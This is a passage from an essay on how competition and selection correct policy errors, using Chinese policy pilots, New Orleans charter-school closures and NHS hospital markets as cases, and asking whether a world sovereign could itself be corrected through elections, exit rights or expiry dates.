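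The second distortion was extra effort. During a trial, local governments spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested, and even more where leaders had strong career incentives. When a policy went national, the places that had not taken part in the trial did not raise their spending in the same way.

Wang and Yang tested whether Beijing allowed for these distortions, and found that it partly rewarded policies for the luck and effort of the places that tested them. They used windfalls from land sales, which depended on a county's terrain and national interest rates and were unrelated to the policy's merits. If such a windfall doubled a test county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. If a markedly more ambitious local leader arrived partway through a trial, the chance rose by 7.1 points.

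When the central government extended policies from the test sites to the whole country, their measured effect on local growth fell by 74%. Counties that resembled the test sites benefited most, so the system tended to produce policies that suited richer places. In the revised version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025) still conclude that the central government was "not fully sophisticated" in reading the results.

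The centre may have favoured rich sites because it wanted capable testers. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) points out that the centre often leaves the details of a policy to local governments, and that capable ones may work out methods the rest can learn from. Wang and Yang's evidence gives this interpretation limited support. If it were right, the bias towards rich sites should have been strongest for complicated policies, but it was slightly stronger for simple ones. Wang and Yang also don't estimate whether China would have done better without trials. Even a biased trial may prevent a disaster, and nearly half of these policies never reached the whole country.

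In these experiments, Beijing spread apparent successes too readily, which contradicts the critics' expectation that a sovereign will hold back successful variants. But the records begin when the central government endorses an experiment. They leave out local initiatives that it stopped early or ignored, so we cannot tell from them how often an official met Zeng's fate.

### Rivals who would not copy one another

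*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traces policies through 3.7 million documents issued between 2004 and 2020. About 80% of new policy ideas began with local governments. Roughly two-thirds of those spread to several other cities within three years, and nearly a quarter became national pilots or directives.

Competition for promotion encouraged officials to invent policies but discouraged them from copying each other's. When the politician who created a policy left his post, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40%, which suggests that he had been encouraging its spread to advance his own career. Cities were less likely to learn from each other when their leaders had similar ages, education and experience, and so were likely to be competing for the same jobs. Luo and colleagues give the example of car licence plates, which Shanghai auctioned and Beijing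 distributed by lottery. Independent states have less of this problem, because a president who copies a neighbour's tax system isn't helping a rival for his next job.

After 2013 China's central government changed what it rewarded. Until then, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative had about an 8% better chance of promotion. That advantage disappeared, and officials who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly gained a similar one. Local governments became twice as likely to repeat central directives word for word. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms on Beijing's orders.

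Luo and colleagues estimate that industrial policies imposed from above suited local industry 18–22% less well, and that this mismatch cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output. They estimate that the economic costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits, though it may have served other aims, such as political control. For decades, local officials had strong incentives to experiment, and the central government removed those incentives without having to consult anyone whose career depended on them.

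### School closures in New Orleans

Louisiana took competition further than China did by removing organisations that failed. Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of New Orleans in August 2005. The city's school district had ranked second-lowest in Louisiana, which itself ranked second-lowest among American states, according to Education Next's *New Orleans Reforms Boost Student Performance*. Within a year all the public-school employees had lost their jobs, the teachers' contract had lapsed, and the state had taken over most of the schools.

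The state handed most of the schools to charter operators, private and usually non-profit organisations that run public schools under contract. Families could apply to schools across the city, and public money followed the pupils. An operator whose pupils did badly in state tests could lose its contract, and the state would close the school or give it to another operator. Operators with good results could take on more schools. Selection therefore worked by both removing weak operators and expanding strong ones, and the children stayed in the school system when their school's operator failed.

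KPBS (2019) reports that the share of pupils who reached "mastery" in tests rose from 6% before the hurricane to more than 30% by 2016, although scores then stagnated or fell. Much of the research comes from Douglas Harris and his colleagues at Tulane University in New Orleans, who compared the city with other hurricane-damaged districts in Louisiana. They credited the reforms with test gains of 8 to 15 percentage points, according to Education Week (2018). Harris and Larsen (2018), in *What Effect Did the New Orleans School Reforms Have on Student Achievement*, also found that high-school graduation and several college outcomes rose by between 10% and 67% from their earlier levels. Disadvantaged pupils also gained.

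The reforms changed nearly everything at once, so these figures don't show how much selection contributed. *The Effects of Performance-Based School Closure and Charter Takeover on Student Performance* (Bross, Harris and Liu, 2016) estimates this by comparing pupils at closed or transferred schools with similar pupils elsewhere. It attributes roughly 25–40% of the city's total improvement in test scores to closures and takeovers. The rest must have come from other parts of the reform, such as new staff, more freedom for schools and more money.

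School closures had much worse results in Baton Rouge, in the same state, where they reduced graduation rates by more than 10 percentage points, according to Next Steps Blog. Pupils in New Orleans typically moved to better schools, whereas those in Baton Rouge moved, on average, to worse ones. Bross and colleagues' *Extreme Measures* concludes that the effect of a closure depended substantially on whether pupils moved to a better school. The Fordham Institute reports that the researchers attributed the difference to New Orleans' unusual freedom from union constraints, which gave its school leaders more room to make changes.

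That freedom badly hurt the staff. More than 7,000 people lost their jobs, regardless of how well they had done them. Dismissed employees sued and won in two courts, but Louisiana's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2014. About 71% of the city's teachers were Black before the hurricane, compared with 49% in 2014. Test scores do not measure the kind of loss that the education scholar Kristen Buras describes in *Charter Schools, Race, and Urban Space* (2014). She argues that the reforms took schools and jobs away from Black communities that had built them up over generations.

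Critics also dispute the measured gains. Many poor families never returned after the storm, so the pupils were not the same. Harris and Larsen checked for this and concluded that the change in pupils explained little of the improvement. Others argue that money, rather than competition, raised results. Christian Buerger and Harris found in a 2017 study that the reforms had increased operating spending per pupil by 13% compared with similar districts. Schools whose survival depends on test scores also have a strong reason to teach to the test, although the gains in graduation and college entry suggest that pupils learned more than how to pass tests.

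Some schools improved their position by choosing their pupils. The education researcher Huriya Jabbar interviewed the leaders of 30 New Orleans schools for *"Every Kid Is Money"* (2015), and about a third described ways of selecting or excluding pupils. The authorities responded with a central admissions system and common expulsion rules, which no school could have imposed on the others.

### English hospitals and the price of an operation

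The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) gave English hospitals a more direct reason to compete for patients. From 1991, hospitals sold their services to local health authorities and some family doctors at negotiated prices, and a hospital that lost contracts lost income. The government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997.

*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) compared hospitals that had many rivals within thirty minutes' drive with hospitals that had few. It measured quality by deaths after heart attacks, which are common and dangerous. Ambulances usually take heart attack patients to a nearby hospital, so a good hospital doesn't attract the sickest patients and end up with a misleadingly high death rate.

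Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates. The gap was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition more than offset the benefit of better medical technology. In the published version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) also found shorter waiting times in competitive areas. They think hospitals improved the aspects of care that buyers could see by reducing quality where buyers couldn't see it.

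England tried again in the 2000s, this time with the government fixing the price of each type of treatment. From 2006 it let patients choose their hospital and gave them information about quality and waiting times. *Death by Market Power*, by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, uses records from 162 hospitals to compare changes in areas where competition was more and less feasible. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, while their treatment cost no more. The estimated fall in heart attack deaths was roughly 3% for each 10% reduction in a standard measure of how much a few hospitals dominate an area.

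A simple calculation can explain why competition had opposite effects. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients at a price of 100 and a cost of 90 each, which leaves it with 10,000 to spend on new equipment. Under fixed prices, it can attract patients only by improving care, at an extra cost of 2 per patient. Under negotiated prices, it can instead worsen care in ways that buyers don't notice, save 2 per patient, and lower its price by 2. Either change brings in 5% more patients if the hospital has few rivals and 30% more if it has many.

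| Rule and response | Surplus with few rivals | Surplus with many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, better care | 1,050 × 8 = 8,400 | 1,300 × 8 = 10,400 |
| Negotiated price, worse care | 1,050 × 10 = 10,500 | 1,300 × 10 = 13,000 |

When prices are fixed, better care is profitable only for the hospital with many rivals. Having that many rivals when prices are negotiated raises the reward for worse care from 500 to 3,000. In both cases, competition strengthens whatever incentive the rules create. A fixed price helps only if the government sets it high enough. At a price of 91 in this example, a hospital would lose money on every patient by providing better care.

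### The dispute over the second market

Not everyone accepts the second result. When the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, proposed extending competition, Bevan and Skellern of the London School of Economics reviewed the evidence in the *BMJ* and questioned whether it supported his plans. Allyson Pollock, Alison Macfarlane and colleagues went further in *No Evidence That Patient Choice in the NHS Saves Lives* (2011). They objected that people having heart attacks do not choose their hospital, so letting patients choose where to have planned operations could hardly have saved them. Hospitals with many rivals are also mostly in cities, where new emergency treatments may have arrived sooner.

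Defenders answer that competing for planned operations may improve a hospital's management, and that better management helps emergency patients too. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), a separate study of the 2006 reforms, also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in competitive areas. The results from the 2006 reforms are still somewhat harder to explain than those from the 1990s market, because they depend on this indirect effect, while a hospital that saves money on emergency staff harms emergency patients directly. But critics who reject heart-attack deaths as a measure of quality would also have to give up much of the evidence against the 1990s market.

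*The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015), by Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper and colleagues, gets round the problem of cities by using electoral politics. English governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where they expect a close election. In 2001, a retired doctor took a government minister's seat after the local hospital had lost its emergency department. Hospitals near such constituencies therefore have more rivals, for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. The study found that these hospitals had better management and that more of their heart-attack patients survived. This result supports competition, but the method depends on governments keeping hospitals open to save votes, which is what critics expect of a sovereign.

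Failing hospitals seldom disappeared for financial reasons either. In 2020 the government wrote off £13.4 billion of debt owed by NHS hospital trusts, much as national governments have bailed out indebted regions. The government did sometimes remove a failing organisation. Patients at Stafford Hospital suffered appalling care in the late 2000s under managers preoccupied with finances and official targets. In 2014 the authorities dissolved the trust that ran the hospital, and neighbouring trusts took over its buildings and services. By then the inquiries and public anger had lasted about five years.

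### From hospitals to whole societies

Researchers could tell which of England's hospital markets had worked better because everyone agrees that fewer heart-attack patients should die. Whole societies have no such agreed measure. Even with that measure, nobody showed that deaths had risen until English hospitals had competed on price and waiting times for years.

Officials, operators and staff had real stakes in the competition, which changed how they behaved without anyone having to destroy a community. But they competed under rules they could not test. Chinese counties could experiment with their budgets but not with multiparty elections, and New Orleans schools could try new ways of teaching but not a system without state tests. England never tested its two hospital markets against each other, because the whole country moved from one to the next. The government turned against the first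 market in 1997, six years before Propper and colleagues reported the extra deaths, so their findings cannot have been the reason.

Governments also learned from places they didn't control. Heilmann dates China's largest economic reforms to three shocks from abroad: the collapse of the Soviet Union, the Asian financial crisis and the negotiations to join the World Trade Organization. China had experimented with its state-owned firms since the 1980s while their debts grew. His working paper *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) concludes that the experiments helped prepare for broad reform but that pressure from abroad triggered it.

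The boundary with Hong Kong had supplied an even plainer comparison. In the 1970s, large numbers of people risked their lives to leave Guangdong province for the British colony, where wages were many times higher. When local officials raised the problem with Deng in 1977, he told them that the cause was bad policy and that the army couldn't solve it. Three years later China opened a special economic zone at Shenzhen, on the Guangdong side of the boundary. The comparison with Hong Kong, unlike the experiment in Shenzhen, had not needed Beijing's permission.

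## Who would correct the errors of the sovereign itself?

Beijing could compare Guangdong with Hong Kong because another power governed Hong Kong. A world sovereign could compare its licensed societies with one another, but it would have no other sovereign to compare itself with. This matters most for the top-level rules, which bind every society and include those for judging which societies have done well.

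Suppose a sovereign licenses ten societies and forbids all of them to lend money at interest. Their welfare scores range from 40 to 60, but without the ban they would range from 60 to 80. Competition can spread the best society's methods until all ten score 60, but it cannot reveal the 20 points lost to the ban, because every society lives under it. In Price's equation, the covariance between fitness and a trait is zero when every society has the trait to the same degree, so even very strong selection among the ten would not remove the ban.

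The sovereign could lift the ban in one society and watch what happened, but only if it already suspected that the ban did harm. It could also change a rule everywhere and compare the years before and after, although other things would change in the meantime. Neither method can test who should be sovereign, since nobody can try out a different world government in one province.

### Hanson on central power and lock-in

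MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition, but Hanson thinks those institutions could themselves freeze values. In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson adds that MacAskill never considers this danger in the regulations he favours.

MacAskill worries more about advanced AI. Software does not age and people can copy it exactly, so an organisation that took over the world with AGI might preserve its values indefinitely. Hanson replies that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. He thinks values would stay fixed only under a power that kept its own values stable and suppressed departures from them everywhere. A body that regulates competition between all societies already has much of the power needed to suppress such departures.

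Hanson's reply also weakens his own warning. If the values of long-lived organisations usually change, a world authority's values probably would too, so they would not be locked in. But no competitor would correct the changes, and on Hanson's account of cultural drift, uncorrected changes are mostly for the worse. An authority whose values changed could therefore do as much damage as one whose values stayed fixed.

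Hanson had taken some comfort from the incompetence of governments. He writes in *Beware Competent World Govt* that present forms of government seem to become less competent or accountable as they grow, so a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. But futarchy, a form of government he invented, might remove that limit.

In a futarchy, people vote on goals and the government uses prediction markets to choose policies. Suppose a legislature measures the country's success on a scale from 0 to 100. When someone proposes a policy, traders buy and sell two contracts, each of which pays the country's later score. The government cancels and refunds trades in the first contract if it rejects the policy, and trades in the second if it adopts it. If the first contract trades at 62 and the second at 58, traders expect the policy to add four points, so the government adopts it.

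Hanson imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. That government might be very good at preventing rivals while cultural drift shrank humanity "comfortably toward extinction". He thinks a large regional futarchy might instead save civilisation if it had a long-term goal that a collapse would defeat. The markets could forecast equally well in both cases.

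Voters could still change a bad goal as long as they kept the vote. But suppose someone proposed to postpone the next election. Traders would price the proposal by how well it served the existing goal of self-preservation, and those who expected new voters to weaken the government would put a high price on postponement. Better forecasts would then make the government more likely to abolish the one procedure that could correct its goal. The constitution could forbid the use of markets to decide anything about elections, but someone would have to enforce that rule.

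### Losing the outside world

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how the absence of rivals would affect a world government's leaders. He asks why the Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died, and rejects the idea that failure forced them to change. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

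Caplan argues that later leaders lost faith, mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials saw more of those countries than anyone else. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Albania did, but it would then stop learning from abroad and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it.

A totalitarian world government would face no such choice. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its leaders would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against changes that threaten the regime.

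Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that if it later became totalitarian, there would be no free countries outside it.

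Caplan's account of why the regimes softened rests on very few cases, and North Korea fits it poorly so far. Three generations of one family have ruled there while South Korea grew rich next door. Licensed diversity would preserve some of the evidence that Caplan thinks leaders need, because officials would see that some societies were freer and happier than others. But that evidence would mostly discredit the governments of the unhappy societies. The sovereign could take credit for licensing the happy ones, and could end the comparison by revoking their licences.

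The law professor Ilya Somin, who supports free migration, is more concerned that ordinary people could not migrate away from a world state. He opposes a world state for this reason in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) and again in the Cato Institute essay where he doubts whether federal constitutions can restrain a central government for long.

Somin thinks people choose better when they decide where to live than when they vote. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. Someone who chooses where to live gets what she chooses, so she has good reason to learn about it first. Somin concedes that a world state might open its internal borders and give people more choice than they have now. But many governments restrict movement within their own territory, and he sees no guarantee that a world state wouldn't do the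 same.

Somin also warns that small risks accumulate. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, its chance of remaining democratic for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. (Somin gives 37% as the chance of dictatorship, which is really about 63%, so he understates his own case.)

How long a dictatorship lasts matters as well as how likely it is to begin. Suppose a democracy has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any year, and a dictatorship has a 4% chance of becoming a democracy again, partly because freer neighbours set an example and shelter its opponents. In the long run, the country would be a dictatorship 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the time. If losing those neighbours cut the yearly chance of recovery to 0.1%, the share would rise to about 91%. The critics' case therefore requires only that a world government would take much longer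 to recover than other governments, even if it were no more likely to become a dictatorship.

### Removing rulers without bloodshed

The philosopher Karl Popper described a way to correct rulers that needs no foreign rival. He wrote in Der Spiegel (1987) that there are only two forms of state, "those in which it is possible to get rid of a government without bloodshed" and those in which it isn't. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he argued for a two-party system, in which a party that loses votes usually loses office, whereas a party in a coalition can lose votes and stay in government.

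Popper thought science worked in a similar way. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he wrote that an animal perishes with its false beliefs, while scientists try to let their false theories die in their place. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted the institutions of an open society to share this critical spirit. On his view, correcting an error requires eliminating something, but a society can survive the removal of a policy or a government.

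Simon Goldstein, who proposed arranging selection among civilisations so that it favoured welfare, defends elections in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper with the legal scholar Peter Salib. The paper argues that markets under democratic government are the best institutions even for a far future with advanced AI and settlements in space. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote out the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. The losing side accepts the result because it may win next time.

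A simple model shows how little voters need to know. Suppose that half of all new governments are good and half are bad, and that voters judge correctly 70% of the time which kind they have. At each election they replace the government if they think it is bad, and the new one is again equally likely to be good or bad.

- A good government gives way to a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- A bad government gives way to a good one with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

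In the long run, 70% of governments are good (0.35/(0.35 + 0.15)). A spell of bad government lasts about three terms on average. If the first ruler held power for life, the chance of a good one would be 50%, and a bad one would stay until he died.

Goldstein and Salib think regular elections will become more valuable for correcting mistakes. The far future is harder to predict, so governments will make more mistakes, and without elections a dictator with a very long life could keep a bad policy in place for centuries. But elections are also harder to sustain when power is easier to lock in. If the winner of one election might be able to stay in power forever, the loser can no longer count on another chance and has less reason to hand over power.

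They answer that only an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could lock in values, and that no such institution has ever existed. They add that elections, separated powers and individual rights help prevent one from forming, and they doubt that the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create one. This is an argument against having a world sovereign, not a way to correct one that already exists. In their sketch of a civilisation spread across many planets, wider federations make weaker demands, and the widest sets only the basic rules for peaceful relations. It would probably be too weak to count as a singleton.

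### When the voters' values are the mistake

Voters can tell when they are in a recession or losing a war, but they may not notice a wrong they approve of. In the model above, suppose that voters' values mislead them so badly that they mistake bad governments for good ones, and good for bad, 70% of the time. They would then have a good government only 30% of the time, which is worse than picking one at random and keeping it. Holding elections more often would not help, because voters would keep removing the better governments.

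White voters in the American slave states could dismiss their governments without bloodshed, and they used their votes to protect slavery. After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from spreading, eleven of the fifteen slave states tried to leave the Union. Slavery ended there only after a civil war that killed at least 600,000 people.

Giving the vote to people who suffer a wrong can solve part of the problem, since enslaved people would hardly have voted for slavery. But animals, young children and people not yet born cannot vote. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) describes the philosopher Evan Williams's argument that every generation, including the present one, is probably committing some grave wrong that it cannot recognise. Any particular suspicion of such a wrong may be unlikely to be right, but if there are many independent ones, at least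 one probably is.

Philosophers disagree about what corrects such errors. *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* criticises Elizabeth Anderson's view that the powerful revise their values mainly because the people they have wronged resist them. Animals and future generations cannot resist in this way, yet many countries have laws that protect animals, children and the environment, so at least some people in power must have changed their minds for other reasons.

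Goldstein and Salib reply that their case for liberalism doesn't depend much on moral progress, because markets can promote welfare even when the people in them are selfish. By welfare they mean the satisfaction of preferences. They accept that locked-in values would be more worrying if welfare instead consisted of goods such as pleasure or friendship, which people might fail to pursue. But even on their definition, markets and elections respond to preferences only if somebody spends money or votes on them, so a caged hen's preferences have an effect only if people act on its behalf.

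They also argue that people cannot avoid uncomfortable moral truths forever without suffering for it. A moral visionary who retreats to the desert may die there, while one who tries to persuade others must also hear their arguments. This argument relies on competition, because a sovereign that protected isolated societies from rivals and rescued them from hardship would let them ignore everyone else's arguments without consequence.

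### The long reflection

Some philosophers hope that argument can correct values if people have enough time. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity begin the long reflection once it has reduced the risk of destroying itself to a low level, and put off irreversible steps until people are confident of what they want. MacAskill is willing to spend many centuries on this before people settle other stars. Other proposals range from tens of thousands of years to a million.

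Ord guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough to keep humanity safe, and he does not ask for a single world state. Hanson (2021) objects in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* that preventing irreversible change would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, because ordinary choices about work, technology and family life add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to undo. He argues that stopping such changes for centuries would require a real world government, and that by the end people might regard a static world as normal and even ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely.

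Goldstein and Salib raise a similar difficulty. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in two centuries, so a society that wanted to spend two centuries preparing for such a change would first have to prevent it. If the long reflection only means that free societies keep debating their values, it is unclear what the proposal adds, because they have been doing that for centuries.

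The plan also assumes that deliberation changes values, which Hanson doubts. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress* he compares moral argument with statistics. When a researcher uses a statistical test, others can usually identify it and trace it to its inventor, and the details of the test affect the result. The moral arguments people cite today look much like ones known long ago, including ancient criticisms of slavery and of inequality between men and women. He infers that people mostly use moral arguments to justify changes that would have happened anyway. They may behave better because they are richer and safer, or their values may have drifted and they now judge the past by the new ones.

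But an old argument may still have been necessary for a change, even though its age shows that it was not enough by itself. Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished its slave trade while the trade was still valuable, after a mass campaign of petitions. Hanson could answer that Britain was by then rich enough to act on its conscience. His *Testing Moral Progress* discusses the philosopher Michael Huemer's claim that opinion has moved in a liberal direction for millennia, on nearly every issue and in virtually every country. Such a steady trend counts against random drift, but growing wealth could explain it as easily as growing insight.

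Experiments can separate the effect of argument from that of wealth, at least on a small scale. Kumar and May argue in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that reasoning can change attitudes and behaviour on charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat, particularly within social networks. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether it can do so for eating meat in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They randomly assigned more than a thousand students to a class discussion about either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then examined receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed eating it and stayed at 52% among the others.

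That is good evidence that argument can change behaviour without any change in wealth, but we can infer little from it about what argument would do over centuries. The students also had a teacher who wanted them to weigh the reasons, whereas many people who argue in public mainly want to win.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that deliberation could get worse if nothing outside tested it. People who misunderstand their circumstances suffer for it in war and commerce, and the habits of careful thought this encourages may carry over into moral argument. Without that pressure, ideas could spread because they were flattering, signalled loyalty or made dissent risky. But competition is at best a partial safeguard, because the threat of conquest doesn't show whether eating meat is wrong, and rivals have often gained from propaganda.

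Even MacAskill's institute is not confident that people would come to agree on good values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects two arguments for expecting agreement, one from the moral views people already share and the other from past moral progress.

### Who would enforce limits on the sovereign?

A constitution could try to keep the sovereign open to correction by dividing its powers, guaranteeing a right to leave, letting successful societies grow, or setting an expiry date for its charter. Someone would have to enforce each of these measures when the sovereign objected.

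Forethought recommends that several governments share control of any AGI project that might become a world government, so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Sharing power might also improve the rulers' thinking. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that a sole ruler might hear only from people who depend on him. It guesses that most of the benefit of hearing disagreement comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

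Courts and assemblies rarely command soldiers, so divided powers work only if people refuse to obey a ruler who oversteps. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In a simplified version with invented numbers, a ruler takes 3 from society A. A can recover the 3 only if society B also resists, and each society loses 1 by resisting. B gets nothing back, so it has a selfish reason to help only if it thinks the ruler, if unopposed, has more than a one-in-three chance of taking 3 from B later.

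Both societies must also agree that the ruler has abused power. A clear constitution helps, because each society can expect the other to recognise the same violation. Designed diversity makes agreement harder. A religious society and a secular one may disagree about what counts as abuse, and the ruler can buy the support of one while mistreating the other.

A sovereign restrained in this way could still be a singleton. Bostrom's definition allows for a moral code that everyone has reason to obey and enforce, and a constitution could play the same role. The sovereign's officials would be replaceable, but nobody could easily correct a mistake in the constitution. If the separate powers had their own armies and could fight one another, there would be several top authorities and no singleton.

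A guarantee of exit means little if people can move only between societies under the same sovereign. The 1977 Soviet constitution went further and gave each republic the right to secede. When Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, Moscow cut off its oil and reduced its gas supply, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius. Moscow recognised Lithuania's independence that September, after a failed coup had crippled the Soviet government. Britain left the European Union peacefully in 2020, but the Union had no army and was never a singleton. If a world sovereign let societies leave and defend themselves, there would soon be independent states outside it, which would restore the outside comparison Caplan values but mean that the sovereign was no longer a singleton.

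A right for successful societies to grow conflicts with MacAskill's suggestion to cap the population of any one country. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that such a cap would also make migration a poor test of which societies are better, because nobody else could move to the most attractive one once it was full. MacAskill models the cap on antitrust law, which generally allows a company to keep a monopoly it won by making better products. By the same reasoning, a society could grow as large as births and voluntary migration made it.

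A society that kept growing faster than the others would eventually threaten the sovereign. Suppose a hundred societies start with economies of equal size, and one grows by 3% a year while the others grow by 1%. After about 235 years, its economy would be as large as the other 99 combined. It could then probably rewrite the top-level rules, as Satsuma and Chōshū did after they overthrew the shogun. A successful variant would then have corrected the sovereign, though it might also lock in its own values. A sovereign would therefore want to stop such a society early, as the fairly secure ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model blocks innovations.

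Forethought's proposed voting system would fix each country's share of the votes, so that no country could seize power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital people. But a society that grew from 1% of humanity to half of it would still have 1% of the votes. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares could become very disproportionate.

Forethought also suggests that the first arrangement should be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. People would understand the problem better by then and could use advanced AI to help. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964 that gave the American member 61% of the votes. After two years of negotiation, a permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited any member to 40%. The United States gave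 up its majority to governments that it did not control and could have built their own satellites.

Expiry dates also work when a higher authority enforces them. The British Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter every twenty years, and ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. In Germany, the Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament for four years. By 1937 parliament contained only Nazis and their allies, who renewed the act that year and again in 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended it by decree.

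A world charter would have no Parliament above it. Its members could refuse to renew it only if they had kept the means to govern and defend themselves without it. But if they had kept those means, the sovereign could not prevent every threat to its own supremacy.
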